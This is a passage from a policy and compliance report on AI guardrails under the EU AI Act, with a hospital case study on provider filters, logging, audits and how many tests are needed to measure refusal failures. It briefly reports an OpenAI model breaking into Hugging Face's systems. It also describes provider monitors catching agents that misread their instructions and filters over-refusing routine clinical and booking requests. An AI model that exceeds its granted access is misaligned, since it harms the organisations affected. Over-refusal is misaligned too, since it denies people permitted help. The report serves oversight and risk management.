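The company no longer has to declare the system's accuracy, test its robustness, assess its compliance, keep logs for six months or assign someone to oversee it. It must still make clear to people that they are talking to an AI system, and follow the rules on marking generated content where they apply. It must also support its staff's understanding of AI, although the Omnibus removed the duty to ensure that this understanding is sufficient.

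Both products use the same model weights. If fine-tuning made the model willing to explain how to commit fraud, any member of the public could ask the chatbot for help, but only the company's recruiters could ask the screening tool. Refusals matter most when people use a product for something other than its intended purpose, but the Act classifies systems by that purpose and so imposes far fewer duties for the chatbot.

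### Whether anyone must test refusals again

No general rule in the Act requires a company to measure refusals again after fine-tuning. However, several duties could require it indirectly.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A recruiter might ask the screening tool to mark down women who may soon become pregnant. The original model might have refused, but the company can't know whether the fine-tuned model would without testing it. This is a convincing reason to think the Act requires new tests of refusals that matter for hiring, but a much weaker reason to test whether the tool refuses requests about weapons.

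The provider of a model with systemic risk has to assess and reduce such risks, including those that arise from the model's use. This duty arguably also covers customers' fine-tuned versions that the provider hosts. That would fill part of the gap for weapons and serious cyberattacks, but the provider could rely on safety classifiers instead of measuring each version's refusals. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, so it is uncertain whether the duty covers fine-tuned versions and whether classifiers would satisfy it.

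The Act deals with guardrails most directly in a ban that took effect on December 2, 2026. It covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Even if a system has another purpose, its provider can't offer it or put it into service if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Under the Omnibus, safeguards can include refusal training, prompt guardrails and filters, and they should withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them. A company that fine-tunes an image generator and builds a product on it would therefore be unwise to rely on tests of the original model.

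These duties leave a gap for low-risk text products, especially when a company fine-tunes a downloaded model. If the model becomes more willing to help with fraud or harassment, the Act doesn't clearly require anyone to check for this, though consumer protection and product safety laws still apply. Lawmakers had a reason to keep duties light for ordinary products, since most companies that customise a chatbot won't cause serious harm. But a short test of whether the model still refuses harmful requests would cost far less than meeting the full set of high-risk duties.

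### What a model provider must pass on

Model providers must give information to companies that plan to build systems on their models. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum:

- the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, release date, distribution methods and licence
- its architecture, number of parameters, and input and output formats
- how it works with other software or hardware, and what a company needs to integrate it
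- where applicable, information about the training, testing and validation data

The list doesn't include attack success rates, false positives or any other test results. The provider must document its evaluation results, but only authorities have an explicit right to request them.

A company could still argue that it is entitled to more, because the annex sets only a minimum. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the information to give system providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties. A known weakness in refusals is plausibly a limitation. But the model provider can withhold trade secrets, and might argue that detailed results would help attackers.

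Providers of open-weight models under a free and open-source licence don't have to supply this information unless the model poses systemic risk. Companies that fine-tune smaller open models, which can easily lose their refusals, may therefore receive the least information.

The Omnibus strengthened the position of companies that turn another provider's system into a high-risk one. The original provider must tell them about known failure modes and give them technical access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The screening company would also need a written agreement with its model supplier on the information and access required to comply, and the two would have to negotiate the details.

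If a model provider doesn't supply the required documents, a company building on the model can complain to the European Commission, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The company has to identify itself, which may deter it if it depends on the provider.

Even complete test results for the original model wouldn't show how well the guardrails work in the screening tool, because the company has fine-tuned the model and its recruiters will make different requests from those in the provider's tests.

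## What a company can decide and prove when it relies on a provider's guardrails

Suppose a hospital group puts an assistant for patients on its website, using a provider's hosted model that the group hasn't fine-tuned. Patients ask how to prepare for a scan or what to do about a missed tablet, and the assistant can look up and move their appointments. It handles 20,000 conversations a month. The group's risk register lists "provider guardrails" as the control that stops the assistant from giving dangerous answers.

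An auditor could object to that entry as follows:

1. A control needs a stated aim, an owner, and records showing that it works.
2. The provider wrote its rules to reduce its own risks, not the hospital's.
3. The hospital doesn't set the thresholds at which the guardrails block a request.
4. Published test results describe the provider's model, not the hospital's assistant.
5. The hospital therefore can't count the guardrails as its own control, however well they work.

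Some companies that make this argument sell their own filters. Netskope's *Why Native AI Guardrails Fail SecOps* (2026) makes most of these points and then promotes Netskope's product. It also overstates the case by describing providers' guardrails as a black box that typically leaves no clear record of what it blocked or why, although several providers do return a reason. Readers can still check most of the argument against the providers' own documentation, without relying on Netskope.

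### Whose risks the rules address

If a patient writes that she has taken too many tablets, the hospital wants her to see an emergency number at once. A filter designed to keep a general-purpose service away from self-harm might block her message, as intended, and show her an error instead of the number.

A company that makes transcription software for psychiatrists had a similar problem. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, reported that Microsoft's self-harm filter kept blocking routine clinical notes, such as a record that a patient had denied suicidal thoughts. The company had already relaxed the filter as far as it could and asked for an exemption. This is one customer's account, but a Microsoft moderator replied that the system has no inherent way to tell a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent.

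The provider's rules also aren't designed to catch many of the errors that worry a hospital, such as telling a patient the wrong fasting time before surgery or moving the wrong person's appointment.

The best reply is that providers see far more attacks than any customer. If one in 500 conversations contained a dangerous request, the hospital would see about 40 a month, too few to learn much about new jailbreaks. That is a good reason to leave the provider's guardrails on, especially for weapons and malware, where the provider and the hospital want the same thing. But attack data doesn't help with questions about overdoses or appointments, because it can't show the provider what this hospital wants to tell its patients.

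### How much a customer can adjust

Customers can set the thresholds for some guardrails. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes filters for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm that grade text as safe, low, medium or high severity. By default they block medium and high. Any customer can make them stricter or looser, separately for requests and answers, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn them off. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* describes a similar choice, from "None" to "High", in Amazon's Bedrock service.

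The filter settings' labels are easy to misread. On Amazon's service, "High" is the strictest setting, and the filter blocks content even when it has low confidence that the content is harmful. On Microsoft's, a threshold of "High" blocks only the most severe content, so it is the loosest setting short of turning the filter off, yet Microsoft's overview of the newer system labels it "most restrictive". A hospital that moved from Amazon to Microsoft and kept its filters on "High" would unintentionally loosen them. Sending a few test messages of known severity would reveal the mistake.

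Changing the filters also doesn't change the model's own refusals. *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes a service that refused ordinary requests, including ones about booking medical appointments, with the violence and self-harm filters at their loosest setting. The refusals stopped when the customer moved the model to another Microsoft region. Nobody established why, but the case suggests that a hospital should test the deployment its patients will use, in the same region.

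Anthropic's classifiers offer customers no comparable setting. They also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. They could therefore block a patient's harmless question because the assistant had opened the hospital's own leaflet on poisoning.

Where a filter is adjustable, the hospital can choose the setting, make a clinician responsible for it, and record each change. It also has to make sure the approved setting is in force, because on Microsoft's service a developer can override it for a single request with a line of code. If the hospital builds its assistant as an agent with its own guardrail, that guardrail completely replaces the model's, but Microsoft lets a company require minimum guardrails for all its model deployments.

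### What a blocked request leaves behind

The records available to the hospital depend on the service. The table is based mainly on Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter*, OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*.

| Service | What the hospital's software receives | Reason given | Further records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | An error for a blocked request, or an answer marked as filtered | Category; severity if the customer turns on annotations | Dashboard of block rates in some regions; detailed logs if the customer sets them up |
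| AWS | A block message in place of the content | Category, confidence and filter strength | Trace of the checks on the request and answer |
| OpenAI | An error | Error code | Optional alerts about agents, sometimes without a reason |
| Anthropic | A normal response marked as a refusal | Usually a policy area | None beyond the response, which the customer has to save |

These records are better than Netskope suggests, but they have gaps. When the model itself declines, rather than a classifier, Anthropic's service returns ordinary text with no code, so the hospital would have to analyse the answers to detect those refusals. Anthropic also warns that monitoring based on error rates will miss its classifiers' refusals, because they arrive as successful responses.

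A more serious weakness of Microsoft's filter is that requests go through unfiltered when it is down or too slow. The response includes an error field when this happens, but the hospital's software has to check for it. A hospital that counted only blocked requests would see the number fall during an outage and might conclude that fewer requests needed blocking.

A company may also lack detailed logs unless someone set them up. Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI* says the service doesn't store resource logs until the customer sets up a destination for them. OpenAI says its alerts "do not provide a complete audit history".

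The provider's internal logs are no substitute for a company's own records. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days to enforce its own policies. If a patient complained about an answer after six weeks, those logs would probably be gone. Hospitals also have reason to ask the provider not to keep patient conversations at all. OpenAI allows this for approved customers, but makes them responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. In August, it began testing a way to look for misuse across conversations without retaining them, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). This system requires the customer to set up its own storage.

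### Whether an outside audit is enough

Companies often rely on controls that someone else operates. For example, a hospital that outsources its payroll gets a report from an independent auditor rather than inspecting the payroll company's computers itself. The auditor tests named controls over a stated period and lists what customers must do themselves. A similar report could also be good enough for guardrails.

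This objection is strong, and the hospital doesn't need to test everything itself. For attacks involving weapons, AISI's and FAR.AI's tests are much better than anything a hospital could run. But they cover particular models at particular times and aren't designed to assure customers that a guardrail kept working all year. They also leave out the hospital's instructions, documents and patients. A certificate that the provider manages AI properly also doesn't show how often the assistant would give a dangerous answer about paracetamol.

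Even if an audit covers the model a company uses, it may cover a different guardrail. Anthropic updated its biology classifier on August 6, 2026, on its own services first, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow. For a time, two customers using the same model through different services could have had different classifiers, so an audit report would have to state which service it covered.

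The auditor's objection therefore applies to the entry as the hospital wrote it, but not to everything the hospital does with the guardrails. In the register, the hospital could list the provider's guardrails as a supplier's safeguard, supported by outside tests, and its own settings, limits and tests as controls.

### Who decides, and what the hospital can show

Cloud companies and their customers often write down who does which part of the security work, an arrangement called a shared-responsibility model. The cloud company might protect the data centre, for example, while the customer manages passwords and settings. A version for the assistant could look like this:

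| Decision | Provider's part | Hospital's part | Record the hospital holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to refuse | Banned uses and the model's trained refusals | Which medical subjects to cover, and what to say instead of answering | Policy approved by a named clinician |
| How strict to be | Fixed classifiers | Adjustable filters and any filter of its own | Settings, with dates and approvals |
| Who gets exceptions | Whether to grant them | Whom to put forward, and what each login can reach | Applications, replies and access lists |
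| When rules change | Updates to models and classifiers | When to adopt a new model, while the old one is available | Version history and test results |
| When to switch off | Blocking a user, the hospital or everyone | Turning off the assistant or one of its functions | Incident log and results of drills |

The hospital has least influence over exceptions. In managed workspaces, OpenAI limits its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity to approved internal users and doesn't let organisations extend it to customers or third parties. The Microsoft moderator told Müller that the company generally expects certain conditions to be met before it relaxes filters for clinical use, including verified clinician logins, full audit logs and documented patient consent. A tool for psychiatrists might meet those conditions, but a public assistant couldn't offer verified clinician logins.

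Records also help a company contest repeated wrong blocks by a provider. OpenAI asks for the exact safety message and the model involved. A hospital that shows patients a friendlier message without saving the original would be unable to provide the exact wording.

Either the hospital or the provider can switch the service off. If the hospital gives each patient an anonymous identifier, OpenAI can block a single patient, but it currently can't reverse the block. A patient blocked by mistake could permanently lose access under that identifier, so the hospital needs another way for patients to get help. Microsoft emails a customer when it has confirmed abuse and usually allows time to explain or fix the problem, except in severe or recurring cases, so someone at the hospital has to be responsible for reading those emails. A provider may also have to withdraw a model without notice, as Anthropic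 did in June 2026.

### What the hospital can own

The most reliable limits work even when the model fails to refuse. For example, a hospital can set up its appointment system to return only the logged-in patient's records, so a jailbreak can't make the assistant reveal anyone else's. The hospital can also use ordinary software to require the patient's confirmation before moving an appointment, and it can give the assistant no access to prescriptions. An auditor can test each of these limits directly and should get the same result every time.

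OpenAI's monitoring of agents shows why such limits need to be outside the model. The monitoring looks for agents that misread their instructions, for example before deleting something, and can sometimes stop the conversation. But the agent keeps working during the review, so the deletion may already have happened, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. OpenAI advises customers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

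The same approach works for patient data. OpenAI's healthcare agreement doesn't cover web searches with live internet access, so a US hospital that relies on that agreement should disable live search in its software. An instruction not to search would be weaker, because the model might not follow it.

The hospital can also add its own filter, which OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests as an option for customers. UC San Diego's *Safety and security* describes using an open-weight OpenAI model to check requests against a policy the deployer writes. The hospital could write a policy that allows questions about overdoses and sends them to a fixed message with emergency contacts.

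Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes a similar product that blocks a request if a check fails or times out, whereas Microsoft's filter lets it through. Error messages include the name of the filter responsible, and customers can use a shared request number to match the filter's decision to the original request, provided that request reached the model. The filter reads only one message at a time, so it can miss a conversation that gradually becomes harmful. A general-purpose guard model might also block too many legitimate medical questions, as some did in Li and colleagues' tests.

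Before enforcing a new filter, the hospital can run it without blocking anything. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls this "detect mode", and Databricks has an equivalent. After two weeks, a clinician could read the questions the filter would have blocked and loosen it if many were harmless.

Finally, a company needs its own fallback for when the model refuses or becomes unavailable. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells security products, reports that Hugging Face needed one after an OpenAI model broke into its systems in July 2026. Its usual hosted model refused to help investigate, so it had to switch to an open-weight one. Talos recommends that security teams keep a less restricted model ready for such cases. That is sensible for experts investigating an attack, but a hospital shouldn't send a patient's refused question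 to a model with weaker guardrails. Its fallback could be a fixed page with emergency numbers, and a nurse's phone line for everything else.

### What the voluntary standards ask for

Three widely used frameworks support most of these measures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023 as voluntary guidance. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for how organisations manage AI, and independent bodies can certify organisations against it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published its *AI Controls Matrix* in 2025. The matrix is the most detailed of the three on security and divides responsibility for controls among cloud companies, model providers, application builders and customers.

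| Hospital's measure | NIST | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Controls Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owners, including for suppliers' parts | Yes | Yes | Yes, divided by role |
| Limits on data and actions outside the model | In general terms, through risk controls and human oversight | In general terms, through rules for responsible use | Yes, including access controls |
| Its own tests | Yes, in conditions like those of actual use | Yes | Yes |
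| Reassessment after changes | Regular evaluation | Yes, after significant changes | Yes, through change management |
| Logs | Monitoring in use | Yes, at least while the system is in use | Yes |
| Fallback | Yes, for failures of high-risk third-party AI | No separate control | Yes, through business continuity |

All three leave a hospital to choose the maximum failure rate and the number of tests, so it could follow them all and still have an assistant that often gives dangerous answers.

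### How many tests a failure rate needs

The hospital might start by deciding that the assistant may give harmful answers to at most 1% of dangerous requests. With 40 such requests a month, that limit would still allow about five harmful answers a year. Clinicians may accept that rate for vague advice about sleeping tablets but not for instructions on a fatal dose, so different subjects may need different limits.

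The table extends the rule of three to tests with one or two failures, under the same assumptions. It shows roughly how many test requests the hospital needs to support an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | If no test fails | If one fails | If two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 950 | 1,260 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |

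Allowing no failures takes the fewest tests, but a good assistant will often be rejected. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, the assistant would fail at least one of 300 tests about a quarter of the time. With 630 tests and two failures allowed, it would pass about 97% of the time. The hospital has to choose the number of tests and allowed failures before it starts. Otherwise, staff could keep adding tests after each failure until the result looked acceptable.

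Scoring errors increase the number of tests needed. If an AI judge misses a quarter of harmful answers, 300 tests with no recorded failure provide only as much evidence as 225 tests scored perfectly. The hospital would then need 400 tests to support the 1% limit. Clinicians could read all 400 answers in less than seven hours at a minute each, so the hospital may not need an AI judge for a test of this size.

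The figures apply to each subject separately. If the hospital spread 300 requests evenly across five subjects and found no failures, it would have only 60 tests for overdoses, and the true failure rate for that subject could still be as high as about 5%. To support a limit of 1% for each of the five subjects, the hospital would need 1,500 tests with no failures.

The company also needs to test how often the assistant refuses harmless questions. If it wrongly refused 15 of 300, the rate would be 5%, give or take about 2.5 points. At that rate, an assistant handling 20,000 conversations a month, with one question in each, would turn away about 1,000 patients a month.

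UK AISI offers testing software that records whether a classifier refused a request and, where available, why. It can also send refused requests to a fallback model, so the hospital can test the same combination of models its patients will use. Some tests will look like misuse to the provider, so the hospital should arrange them with the provider first to avoid losing access.

Microsoft recommends measuring again after any change to a guardrail. If nothing changed for a year and the hospital ran 300 new tests each month without a failure, it would have 3,600 tests, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If the provider replaced the model in December, only that month's 300 tests would apply to the new model, and the hospital could again claim only that the rate is below 1%.

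The hospital may not know when a provider has changed a classifier, so it could also run a small test every night. If a change made the assistant fail on 10% of dangerous requests, a test of 50 such requests would catch at least one failure more than 99% of the time. If the failure rate rose only to 1%, the test would catch one about 40% of the time, so it can't replace the larger test.
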